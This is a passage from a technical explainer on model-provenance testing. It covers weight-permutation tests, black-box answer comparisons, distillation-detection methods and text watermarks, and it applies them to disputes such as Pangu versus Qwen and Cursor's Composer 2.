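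Tests that compare models' answers don't have this advantage. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) found that, on its measure, models trained separately on identical data were more similar to each other than fine-tuned models were to their bases.

### A test with an exact error rate

The distance between two models means little unless one knows what distance to expect between unrelated models. Training hundreds of unrelated models to find out would be far too expensive, so Zhu and colleagues instead make rearranged copies of one of the two models, which takes almost no compute.

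In the models they tested, the part of each layer that contains the hidden units computes

D( σ(Gx) ⊙ (Ux) ),

where x is the list of numbers that enters it. G and U are tables of weights with one row per hidden unit, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit. D then combines the units into the output. If someone shuffles the rows of G, the rows of U and the columns of D in the same way, the output stays exactly the same.

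Suppose a developer made model A and suspects that another company built model B from it. The developer first measures how similar A's weights are to B's. The developer then makes 999 copies of A, each with its hidden units in a random order, and measures how similar each copy's weights are to B's.

If B started from its own random weights, then A's order has no special relation to B. Random starting weights favour no order, and ordinary training treats all units alike, so training was just as likely to produce any of the copies as the real A. When the developer ranks all 1,000 versions by their similarity to B, the real A is equally likely to land in any place. Its chance of coming first is therefore 1 in 1,000. If it does come first, the p-value is 1/1000. If 30 copies beat it, the p-value is 31/1000. In general,

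p = (1 + number of copies more similar to B than A is) / (1 + number of copies),

with ties broken at random.

If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 5 in B still resembles unit 5 in A. Shuffling A's units destroys that match, so the original A resembles B more closely than any shuffled copy does.

The guarantee depends only on how the developer trained A. It holds for any training data and requires no assumptions about B, so the developer doesn't have to trust the suspected company. It can fail if the developer treated units differently based on their position when training A, for instance by using a different step size for each, but developers rarely do that.

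The number of copies limits how small the p-value can get. With 999 copies it can't go below 0.001, which may not be low enough for an investigator with many suspect models. Testing 1,000 unrelated models at that level would give about a 63% chance of at least one false match.

A second version of the test gives much smaller p-values without making any copies. For each hidden unit in A, a program finds a counterpart in B, choosing the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible. It then checks whether the counterparts sit in the same positions, using Spearman's rank correlation:

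r = 1 − 6 Σ d² / ( h(h² − 1) ).

Here h is the number of hidden units, and d is the difference between a unit's position in A and its counterpart's position in B. In a layer with four units, if the counterparts are units 1, 2, 3 and 4, every difference is zero and r is 1. If the counterparts are units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0. Four units would line up perfectly by chance once in 24 tries. With 11,008 units, even partial agreement is extremely unlikely unless the models are related. Statisticians know the distribution of r for random orders, so the program can convert r into a p-value and then combine the p-values from all the layers.

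Zhu and colleagues ran both versions on 21 public models of the same design, which make 210 pairs. In 69 of these pairs, the two models were known to be related. Some of the results for Llama 2 were:

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value with 99 copies | p-value from matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 7B | No | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| OpenLLaMA | No | 0.26 | 0.36 |
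| Vicuna 1.5 | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma | Yes | 0.01 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values. Meta made both the original Llama and Llama 2, but the two don't match because Llama 2 started from fresh random weights. Llemma, which descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, still matches Llama 2 after another 750 billion tokens of training, more than a third of the number Meta used to pretrain Llama 2.

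Earlier researchers had rejected the plain distance between weights as evidence because some related pairs were further apart than some unrelated ones. Zhu and colleagues correctly separated related from unrelated pairs using the same distance in the version with 99 copies. The distance was informative, but the earlier work had nothing suitable to compare it with.

The researchers also tested Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model that had leaked from the French company Mistral. It matched Llama 2 70B, which was expected because Mistral's chief executive had said publicly that the company trained it from Llama 2. Two other models of the same design gave p-values above 0.5.

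### Hiding a copy

Anyone who copies a model can defeat the exact test with a few lines of code, by fine-tuning the model and then shuffling its hidden units. The shuffling doesn't change the model's answers, but its units no longer line up with the original's.

Zhu and colleagues therefore designed another test that doesn't depend on the order. It runs the same text through both models and matches their hidden units twice, once using G's outputs and once using U's. If B came from A, both matchings should recover the same shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the two matchings should agree only by chance. Because the model multiplies the outputs of G and U together unit by unit, the researchers conjecture that a copier can't, in general, shuffle G and U differently without breaking the model.

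The researchers have no proof that this test's results are true p-values. But on the 141 unrelated pairs, the results were spread about evenly between 0 and 1, as true p-values would be, and for every related pair the result was practically zero. The researchers also tried to defeat the test. They took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced the hidden units of one layer with twice as many new ones, trained from scratch to imitate the old ones. They did this for each of the 32 layers separately, and the test found the relationship every time, even in the replaced layer. This is encouraging, but they didn't test replacing all the layers at once, which a determined copier could do.

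The same test can trace parts of a model. Meta made the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 by cutting down Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and identified which layers Meta had probably kept. In the first layer, Meta had kept 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units, apparently spread evenly across the original.

A match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both were derived from a third. It shows only that the models share the same random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues count a student model as independent of its teacher if it began from its own random weights, no matter how much of the teacher's text it learned from. Even if all of Anthropic's accusations against Moonshot are true, comparing Kimi's weights with Claude's would show no sign of it.

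### Other measures and family trees

Other researchers have looked for quantities that stay the same when someone rearranges a model. HuRef, a method that Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, multiplies certain tables of weights. Shuffling the columns of one table and the rows of the next in the same way changes both tables but not their product. The product also stays the same if someone doubles every weight in one table and halves every weight in the other. HuRef compares the products from two models using cosine similarity, which treats each set of numbers as an arrow and measures how closely the arrows point in the same direction. A result of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.

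HuRef can still detect a reused model after simple attempts to disguise its weights. Zhu and colleagues found other changes to the weights that prevent HuRef from detecting the relationship between two models, but their own order-free test still detects it.

REEF, published by Jie Zhang and colleagues, compares what happens inside two models as they process text. Researchers give both models the same set of texts and record the internal activity that each text produces. For each model they then make a table of how similar the activity is for every pair of texts. REEF measures how closely the two tables agree:

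similarity = Σ K·L / √( Σ K² · Σ L² ),

where K and L are matching entries in the two tables, after an adjustment that removes their averages. Reordering the hidden units changes neither table, and the two models can have different sizes. The weakness is that models may also come to treat similar texts alike because they learned from similar data. A high score therefore has more possible explanations than a match between individual hidden units.

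Unlike the exact test, neither method has a known error rate. Researchers usually choose a threshold that separates the related and unrelated models in their collection, and nobody knows how often a new pair of unrelated models would exceed it. Qiu and colleagues criticize most existing provenance methods for this.

Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues tried to reconstruct whole family trees of models. Their method links models whose weights are close together, then infers which model in each link came first from the number of unusually large weights, which fine-tuning tends to change in a consistent direction. This addresses a question that Zhu and colleagues leave open, but the pattern may not hold for every kind of training.

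The distance between two models' weights is, on its own, a poor guide to which model descends from which. In *Altair-Nidhogg*, one fine-tuned version was 6.34 units from the original model and between 6.52 and 7.46 units from the other fine-tuned versions, so it was barely closer to its parent than to its siblings. If the original had never been published, a researcher could easily have mistaken one sibling for the parent of another.

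### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains several alternative blocks of hidden units, called experts, and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can make such a model by copying an ordinary model's hidden units into several experts and training further, a process researchers call upcycling. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had upcycled Qwen to make Pangu Pro MoE.

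*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using the weights in attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens. Attention uses four tables of weights, known as Q, K, V and O. For each table in every layer, the researchers calculated the standard deviation of the weights, which measures how widely they are spread. This gave four curves per model, showing how the spread changes from the first layer to the last. The researchers then rescaled the curves to a common average and range of variation, and calculated the correlation between the curves of different models.

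The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models in the paper's main comparison fell between 0.3 and 0.7. The method also gave the expected result in several known cases, including a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from one of its own. The spread of the weights outside attention was also very similar in Pangu and Qwen.

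Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). Critics had also found a Qwen copyright notice in the code that Huawei released with the model. Huawei replied that it had used open-source code and labelled it as the licences require (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). This is a fair answer to that point, because the notice shows that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, and a company can train its own weights from scratch using another company's code. Alibaba had not commented at the time, and the accusers' GitHub page had been taken down.

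The correlation is suspicious, but it is much weaker evidence than it looks. HonestAGI did compare the pair with other models, which many such accusations fail to do. But twelve models make only 66 pairs, so even the most similar pair can't have a p-value below about 0.015. Some pairs of Qwen models reached a correlation of 0.9, though Alibaba didn't necessarily build one from the other. The paper doesn't report how often its method makes false accusations.

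The curves also reduce billions of weights to a few dozen points. If the spread changes gradually from layer to layer, neighbouring points carry much the same information, and two curves can correlate strongly by chance, just as any two rising straight lines have a correlation of exactly 1.

A low correlation wouldn't have cleared Huawei either. Someone could multiply all the V weights in a layer by 3 and divide the O weights by 3 without changing the model's answers. They could give those two curves almost any shape by using a different factor in each layer.

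HonestAGI didn't use a better test that Zhu and colleagues had published in February 2025. Their order-free test works on models of different designs, and both companies had released their weights, so HonestAGI could have run it.

Later reports concern Huawei's staff more than its weights. Wang Yunhe, who ran the lab at the time, wrote on Huawei's internal network that Pangu was not developed entirely from scratch, but that its open-source components came legitimately from public sources, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *华为多名AI人才离职创业！90后 "盘古少帅" 新公司估值达1亿美元* (2026). "Components" could mean code, weights or both. In its own statement, Huawei referred to code for some basic components, according to a newspaper report, 羊城晚报's *华为人才离职创业公司估值1亿美元，曾获北大智能科学系博士学位* (2026).

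Wang left Huawei in March 2026 and gave an interview that August, 网易's *对谈华为前大模型负责人王云鹤* (2026). Wang described proposing in 2025 that Huawei convert a mature ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, though colleagues didn't agree on the plan. HonestAGI alleged that Huawei used this technique, known as upcycling. But upcycling is common, Huawei had ordinary models of its own, and Wang didn't say which model the proposal involved. The accusation remains unproven, but the interview reports that the dispute made it harder for Wang to raise money for a new company, even though investors looked into the matter and were satisfied.

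### Solar Open and the normalisation layers

Upstage, a South Korean company, faced a similar accusation in January 2026. Its model Solar Open had normalisation layers very similar to those of a GLM model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The response was that unrelated models score about as high on the same measure of similarity.

Normalisation layers keep the numbers inside a model within a convenient range. Each contains a short list of weights, which in most designs all start at exactly 1, and training often leaves them positive and fairly close together. Two such lists will point in nearly the same direction whatever happened in training. For two unrelated lists with the same average m and the same standard deviation s, the cosine similarity is about

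m² / (m² + s²).

If the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1, the expected similarity is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Models built independently by two companies could easily get that score. Subtracting the average from each list first leaves only the pattern of differences, and the expected similarity falls to about zero.

The same 0.99 would be overwhelming evidence of reuse if it came from the large tables of weights elsewhere in the model. Those weights are scattered on both sides of zero, so unrelated tables have a cosine similarity close to zero. Only a comparison with unrelated models can show whether a high score is evidence of reuse. The accusers would have seen the problem if they had first run the measure on a few models from other companies.

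Yoon and colleagues had left normalisation layers out of their own method, for the different reason that a copier can easily alter them.

### Composer 2

Outsiders couldn't run any of these tests on Composer 2, because Cursor sells access to the model without releasing the weights. A much cruder piece of evidence, a model name containing "Kimi", led to Cursor's admission in March 2026.

A name is generally weak evidence, because a developer can leave an old label in place after replacing the model behind it, or copy a configuration file from another project. Here the name was enough to prompt an admission from the company, so this dispute had the clearest outcome of the three despite having the least technical evidence.

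If Cursor had denied building on Kimi K2.5, a third party with confidential access to Cursor's weights could have settled the question by comparing them with Kimi K2.5's, which Moonshot has published. Cursor's further training would probably not have hidden the relationship, since Llemma still matched Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training.

The result would not have shown how much of Composer 2's skill came from Moonshot. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence that two models are related, not that one inherited more from the other. Vicuna is a lightly modified version of Llama 2, while Llemma went through long further training on code and mathematics, yet both have the same p-value in the table above, the smallest that the researchers' software could represent.

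The distance between the weights is no better as a measure of contribution. The s1 model's mathematics score nearly doubled after 26 minutes of training, which can hardly have moved its weights far. A long round of training on something irrelevant to mathematics could move them much further without raising that score.

Cursor put the base's share of the computing at about a quarter. That share is easy to count, and EU guidance uses computing to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties. But to find out how well Composer 2 would repair software if Cursor had started from another base, Cursor would have to give a different base the same training and test the result. Neither the share of computing nor a perfect match between the weights is enough to work that out.

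## Comparing answers when the weights are hidden

When a developer keeps a model's weights private, as Cursor does with Composer 2, an outsider who suspects the model descends from another can only send it prompts and read the replies. Replies are weaker evidence than weights because unrelated models often give the same ones. For example, nearly every model will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". The outsider therefore again needs unrelated models for comparison.

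### Counting matching tokens

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that compares only the first token of each model's replies. The examiner sends the suspect model and the candidate parent the same unfinished sentences, which could continue in many ways, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile". The similarity of the two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match.

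The examiner then compares the suspect's answers with those of several control models, which resemble the candidate in purpose and ability but can't be the suspect's ancestors. The examiner treats the candidate as the parent only if its answers match the suspect's significantly more often than every control's answers do.

Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the candidate matches the suspect 340 times and the best control 270 times. Treating the two counts as independent samples, the examiner computes

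z = (a − b) / √( 2m(1 − m) / n ),

where a and b are the two shares (0.34 and 0.27), m is their average (0.305) and n is the number of prompts. Here z is about 3.4, so the gap is 3.4 times its typical random variation. The p-value, here the chance of such a gap if both models really matched the suspect equally often, is about 0.0003.

Suppose the examiner found this candidate by screening 200 models, without suspecting any in particular. Any of the 200 could have matched by luck, so the usual correction multiplies the p-value by 200. That gives about 0.07, which is above the customary limit of 0.05, so the same 340 matches are no longer convincing evidence. The examiner can easily address this by testing only that candidate again on 1,000 new prompts. An examiner who already had a reason to suspect the candidate, as Composer 2's users did when they saw Kimi's name, wouldn't need the correction.

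The calculation also ignores the fact that both models answered the same prompts. Suppose the candidate and the control both matched the suspect on the same 200 prompts, which therefore don't help to separate them. Of the rest, the candidate alone matched on 140 and the control alone on 70. If each of those 210 prompts were a coin toss, a split that lopsided would have a probability of about one in a million, which is still convincing after multiplying by 200 to account for the screening. Whether the match remains convincing can therefore depend on which calculation the examiner uses.

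Nikolić and colleagues handle a long list of candidates differently. They pick the model most similar to the suspect from all the candidates and controls. If it is a control, they stop. Otherwise, they test whether it is more similar to the suspect than each of the others, using thresholds that get stricter as the number of comparisons grows.

They tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. The smaller benchmark had 10 base models and 100 fine-tuned descendants, with 1 to 4 billion weights each. The larger one had 57 base models and 383 known descendants, all under a billion weights. Precision is the share of the test's positive verdicts that were right, and recall is the share of real descendants it found:

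| Prompts | Precision, smaller benchmark | Recall, smaller benchmark | Precision, larger benchmark | Recall, larger benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

More prompts find more descendants but also produce more false accusations. The p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts, but unrelated models also differ in how much they resemble the suspect, and with enough prompts any such difference becomes significant. If one model matches the suspect 28% of the time and another 27%, z is 0.5 on 1,000 prompts and 5 on 100,000. With the larger sample, the examiner can be sure that the first model is more similar to the suspect, but a one-point difference is no sign of descent.

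Some unrelated models are very similar. The base models in the larger benchmark matched one another on 33% of prompts on average, but the medium and large versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained separately on the same data, matched on 64%. The choice of controls therefore matters a great deal. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% on the smaller benchmark and below 10% on the larger one, which contains specialised models. If the suspect writes code and none of the controls do, any coding model will look like its parent.

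Precision was close to 100% when the examiner named one suspected parent in advance. This somewhat overstates how well the test would work in practice, because the false parents in that trial were chosen at random, whereas real accusations tend to involve models that already look similar.

### More than one ancestor

A model can have several ancestors in the candidate list, and a test that picks only one will miss the rest. Qiu and colleagues address this with a procedure called Model Provenance Set, which starts by assuming that all the candidates are equally close to the suspect. To test that assumption, a program shuffles the similarity scores among the candidates on every prompt, repeats this a thousand times, and records how close the closest candidate comes by chance. If the real closest candidate is closer than chance can explain, the program moves it into the set of probable ancestors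 and tests the remaining candidates in the same way, stopping when none of them passes.

When two of the 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both in 96% of trials and held 2.1 models on average, so it seldom included a model that wasn't an ancestor. The standard setting used 100,000 prompts per model, though between 15,000 and 70,000 were enough, depending on the number of ancestors.

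The mathematical guarantee is of limited use to an accused company because it limits the chance of leaving out a true ancestor, but not the chance of including a model unrelated to the suspect. It also assumes that unrelated models are equally close to the suspect, which is false for most real lists. The sets in the experiments were small, which is reassuring, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this, and the experiments covered only 455 models with at most 3 billion weights each.

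Qiu and colleagues also propose using the p-value for the whole list as a "non-infringement score" that companies could use to show their innocence. A high p-value shows only that the test found nothing. The score averaged above 0.85 for models with no ancestor on the list, where true p-values would average about 0.5, so it can't be read as a probability of innocence.

### Shared mistakes

Matching tokens depends on the wording of replies, which changes easily. A company can change it by adding its own instructions before every prompt, and a chat model begins its replies differently from a base model, which only continues text. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing which options models choose on multiple-choice questions.

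The source model answers each of 3,000 exam questions several times, with the options reordered so that a habit of answering "B" can't affect the result. Its fingerprint is the 40 best questions on which it reliably prefers the same *wrong* option by a clear margin and an unrelated model seldom makes the same mistake. A schoolteacher who suspects copying also looks at the wrong answers, because many pupils get a question right independently but few make the same odd mistake.

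In one illustration, a descendant of a Qwen2.5 model made the same choice as its source on 32 of 40 random questions, while an unrelated Qwen3 model did so on 21. On 40 selected questions, the descendant matched the source 39 times and the unrelated model 10 times.

The full evaluation covered 770 pairs of models from seven families, including 98 related pairs. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unrelated pairs, Zhang and colleagues' method detected 87.8% of related pairs. The token-matching test of Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4% under the same conditions and ranked pairs hardly better than chance. Most of that gap comes from prompt formats. When Zhang and colleagues sent plain prompts to every model, token matching ranked pairs slightly better than their method did, although theirs still detected more related pairs at the 1% setting. Token matching works well when the examiner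 controls exactly what the model receives, but customers of a commercial service usually don't have that control.

Even with a 1% false positive rate, about half of the models the test flags could be unrelated to the source. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 models, of which 10 descend from the source. The test would flag about nine of those 10, along with about 10 of the 990 unrelated models. The 1% rate is also approximate, because it corresponds to only about seven of the unrelated pairs in the evaluation. And a company that knew where the questions came from could train its model to answer them differently.

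An outsider could have tried this on Composer 2. Building the fingerprint requires the source model's probabilities, which anyone with enough processors can compute from Kimi K2.5's public weights. But the models in the evaluation had at most 14 billion weights. Kimi is stronger and makes fewer mistakes on ordinary exam questions, so the outsider would probably need harder ones.

### Similar training data and the order of training

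Wu and colleagues found with TokenPrint that shared training data makes a model's parent harder to identify. The method compares models on 250 fixed prompts, mostly unfinished factual statements. For each prompt, it lists each model's 20 most likely next tokens, then divides the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33.

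Models with no known relationship scored 0.22 on average, or about 7 shared tokens out of 20. Fine-tuned models and their bases scored 0.39, or about 11 tokens. Models of different sizes trained separately on the same data scored even higher, at 0.48, or about 13 tokens. Models from different organisations also resembled one another strongly when they had been trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, even when one of them was not a transformer, the design that nearly all current language models use.

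The researchers then looked for the bases of five models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The true base ranked first among 33 candidates once and second the other four times. In two of those four cases, the top candidate was the chat version that another developer had made from the same base. Wu and colleagues sensibly present their method as a way to narrow the list of candidates. The method also needs the list of likely tokens, not just the reply, although the top five tokens work nearly as well as the top 20.

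Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues avoided the problem of shared data in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) by using the order of the training data. Language models memorise text seen late in training slightly better than text seen early. A developer who shuffled the training data and recorded the order can check whether a suspect model gives higher probability to the later passages. An unrelated model might have trained on the same passages, but its probabilities would correlate with that random order only by chance. The p-value is therefore exact and needs no control models, for much the same reason as in the weight test that shuffles hidden units.

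They applied this to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers publish the order of their training data. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in a hundred million. But only someone who has the training order can run the test, and they must also estimate the probability that the suspect model gives to particular passages.

All these methods are designed to find the base model, whose weights the developer reused. Pretraining leaves a model with many small tendencies, and fine-tuning on a teacher's text changes relatively few of them. For example, the Stemma benchmark includes a version of Mistral 7B distilled from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and the correct answer for it is Mistral. A test of this kind, like a comparison of weights, could therefore neither support nor refute Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot.

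### Looking for the teacher

Identifying the teacher is harder. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to do this using only the student's text. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the outputs of five candidate teachers: two Llama models, two Mistral models and one of Google's Gemma models. The tasks included summarising articles, answering questions and following instructions.

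The obvious methods failed to identify a student's teacher. The wording of a student's text was about as close to the other candidates' as to its own teacher's, and a teacher did not reliably assign higher probability to its own student's text than to other students' text. The researchers had more success with grammar. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "the old house in" becomes article, adjective, noun, preposition, and used the 50 most common four-word patterns to train a simple classifier on the teachers' text. On the students' text, its accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. Short word sequences scored between 44% and 68%, and did slightly better than grammar on one dataset.

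So students do pick up their teachers' sentence patterns, but the method is wrong at least three times in ten, even when the true teacher is certain to be among five candidates. That error rate is far too high to support an accusation. Real developers also mix several teachers and continue training afterwards, which would blur the patterns further.

A side experiment in the TokenPrint study suggests that what was missing was a comparison with a similar model that hadn't learned from the teacher. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with DeepSeek-V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. The students of R1 didn't stand out as a group (p = 0.13). A Llama model distilled from R1 gave the same first token as DeepSeek-V3 on 79% of prompts, while two Qwen3 models outside the group of R1 students matched it on 86%. However, the ordinary Llama model of the same size matched it on only 69%. Distillation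 seems to have raised the Llama student's agreement with DeepSeek-V3 by 10 percentage points, which is visible only when the two Llama models are compared.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, made that comparison the basis of a test. The examiner needs an earlier model from the suspect's own line, called the reference, and text from each candidate teacher. For each teacher, the examiner computes

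score = L_R − L_S,

where L_R is the average of −log(probability) that the reference gives to the tokens in the teacher's text, and L_S is the same average for the suspect. A high score means that the suspect finds this teacher's text much less surprising than its predecessor did.

Suppose teacher A's text averages 0.50 under the suspect and 0.55 under the reference, while teacher B's averages 0.70 and 1.00. A lower average means the text is easier to predict. Subtracting the suspect's average from the reference's gives scores of 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B, which makes B the likelier teacher. A's text has the lower average under the suspect because it is easy to predict in general.

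The researchers first tested the method on 19 students they had distilled themselves, each from one of three teachers, and it picked the right teacher out of four candidates every time. It then picked R1 out of ten candidates for all seven real models known to have learned from it, including a later version of s1. Even 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher of a small Qwen model. A positive result is therefore very little evidence of how much the student gained, because a developer could leave a detectable trace by training on a few dozen examples without improving the model's abilities.

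Deciding whether there was any teacher at all proved harder than choosing between candidates. The researchers set a minimum lead that the top candidate must have over the next one. When they set it using other students of the same teachers, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and made no false accusations when the true teacher was removed from the list. It missed six of the seven students of a Llama teacher that writes no reasoning traces, because that teacher's influence was too faint. An investigator facing a new model would have to use a minimum lead set on other teachers, and under that condition the test made five false accusations in 19 trials.

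The method also depends on the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers gave it only R1's final answers, its accuracy on the real models fell from 100% to zero. Guessing would have been right a tenth of the time, so removing the traces steered the test toward the wrong teacher. OpenAI and Anthropic hide their models' full traces, which makes it hard for outsiders to identify those models as teachers. The examiner also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to text it didn't write, which few commercial services provide.

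### Recognising a model's style

It is much easier to identify which model wrote a text than to identify which other model it was distilled from. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 replies from each of five 2024 chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a classifier on 10,000 replies from each model and tested it on the rest, where it identified the right model 97.1% of the time.

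Models' replies differ in more than layout. Accuracy in telling apart a group of smaller open models was 96.3%, and it was still 91.4% after the researchers told the models to write plain text without lists or bold type. It stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the replies. Shuffling the words also made little difference, so much of the signal is in which words a model prefers. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Accuracy across four sizes of Qwen2.5 was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing.

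Sun and colleagues warn that models trained on another model's text can inherit its idiosyncrasies, so a resemblance can be a clue to a suspect model's teacher. People sometimes run a suspect's text through a classifier of this kind and treat the answer as the teacher's name, but the 97.1% figure doesn't measure how reliable that clue is. The classifier must choose one of five models even when a sixth wrote the text, so "Claude" may mean only that the other four are even less similar. Measuring how often it misidentifies teachers would require testing it on many students whose teachers are known, as Wadhwa and colleagues did with their own method.

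A match in style is also weak evidence that one model got its capabilities from another. A classifier might well have linked the imitation models of 2023 to ChatGPT, although they had gained hardly any capability from it.

### Resemblance without copying

A model can resemble another model even if its developers never used the other one. People post chatbot answers on forums, publish articles written by models, and share collections of chatbot conversations for others to train on. Developers who gather text from the web collect some of this material, whether or not they intend to.

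In December 2023 Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, refused a user's request on the grounds that it would violate OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that the web was full of ChatGPT's outputs and that xAI had picked some up by accident. This is plausible, but a company that had copied on purpose would say the same thing, and the refusal fits both explanations equally well.

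In either case, some of ChatGPT's text passed into Grok, so a test that identifies ChatGPT as a source is correct in that sense. But the test can't distinguish a company that sent OpenAI millions of requests from one that picked up ChatGPT's text while scraping the web.

Rawat and colleagues had the same difficulty with a test for one teacher, OpenAI's o1, which uses an unusual number of special characters. They measured how much more surprising o1's text becomes to a model, relative to its reference, when plain codes replace those characters. The increase was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students of o1 and near zero for most models with no expected link to it. But for one of Google's Gemma 3 models, which also had no expected link, it was 0.037, far too large to be due to chance. Google might have trained on web text that o1 wrote, or one of Google's own models might also use many special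 characters, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

The confusion is worse when the candidate teachers have learned from each other. In an exploratory test of OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, the highest-ranked teachers were DeepSeek-R1 and a preview version of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ. Taken at face value, this would mean that OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues, whose team includes an OpenAI employee, give good reasons to doubt this. The only OpenAI reference they could find was GPT-2 XL, which is years older. R1 and QwQ may have learned from o1, and o1's hidden traces put it at a disadvantage in the ranking. The same doubts would apply if the test had ranked OpenAI models as the top teachers of a Chinese company's model.

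The result for the finished QwQ-32B is stronger because the preview is a good reference. Alibaba released the preview in November 2024, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. QwQ-32B followed in March, and its text was clearly closer to R1's than the preview's was. Some influence from R1 is therefore likely, though collections of R1's traces were already public by then, and DeepSeek allows others to train on R1's outputs.

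Comparing the suspect with control models can reduce the problem. If text on the web explains why the suspect resembles ChatGPT, other models trained on the web at about the same time should resemble ChatGPT too, so the examiner can check whether the suspect's resemblance is unusually strong. This works only to the extent that the developers collected similar text. If one filtered out chatbot writing and another downloaded a large public set of ChatGPT conversations, their models could differ in how much they resemble ChatGPT even though neither developer sent OpenAI a request.

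Anthropic could test its accusation against Moonshot better than this, because it presumably has at least some of the replies Claude sent to the accounts it blames, and Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights. Anthropic could have Claude answer similar requests again, keep the new answers private, and check whether Kimi gives higher probability to the original replies. Claude's writing on the web should raise the probability of both sets by about the same amount. If Kimi gave clearly higher probability to the original replies, that would be hard to explain unless Moonshot had trained on them, or on copies passed along by someone else.

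## Watermarks and fingerprints planted in advance

Comparisons of ordinary replies rely on features that nobody chose, so an examiner has to estimate how often unrelated models would share them. A developer can avoid this problem by planting a mark based on a randomly drawn secret number. If a rival's model later behaves in a way that depends on that number, anyone who knows the number can calculate the probability of a coincidence. But the developer has to plant the mark before the copying happens. Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude's text in *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026). By then Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, so that watermark can't show whether Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude.

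### The green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues described the best-known text watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). The watermark is applied after a model scores every possible next token and before it picks one.

The developer keeps a secret key, a long random number. Before the model picks each token, the software feeds the key and the preceding token (or the last few) into a hash function, a calculation that always gives the same result for the same input but otherwise looks random. The software uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token, and the model picks a token in the usual way. The lists change at the next position because the preceding token is different.

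Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the bonus is 2, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by e², or about 7.4. If the model gives "big" and "large" a 50% chance each, and only "big" is green, its chance rises to 88%. If the model gives "Paris" a 99% chance after "The capital of France is", that chance stays at least 93% even when "Paris" is red and every alternative is green. The mark is therefore stronger where several words would fit than in facts or exact code. The bonus can also cause errors, since in the second example it could raise the chance of a wrong answer from 1% to 7%. A larger bonus or a smaller green list makes the mark stronger but can distort the text more.

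To check a text, someone with the key recomputes the green list at every position and counts how many tokens are on it. They don't need the model. The standard test for a proportion, which *STAMP Your Content* (2025) also uses with this watermark, is

z = (G − gT) / √( T g (1 − g) ),

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the total and g is the share expected without a watermark. If 560 of 1,000 tokens are green and g is 0.5, the excess is 60 tokens. The typical random variation is √250, or about 15.8 tokens, so z is about 3.8. Unmarked text would score that high about once in 14,000 tries.

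### How a student picks up the mark

That test shows whether the developer's own model probably wrote a text. A developer who suspects distillation wants to know whether another model was trained on such text.

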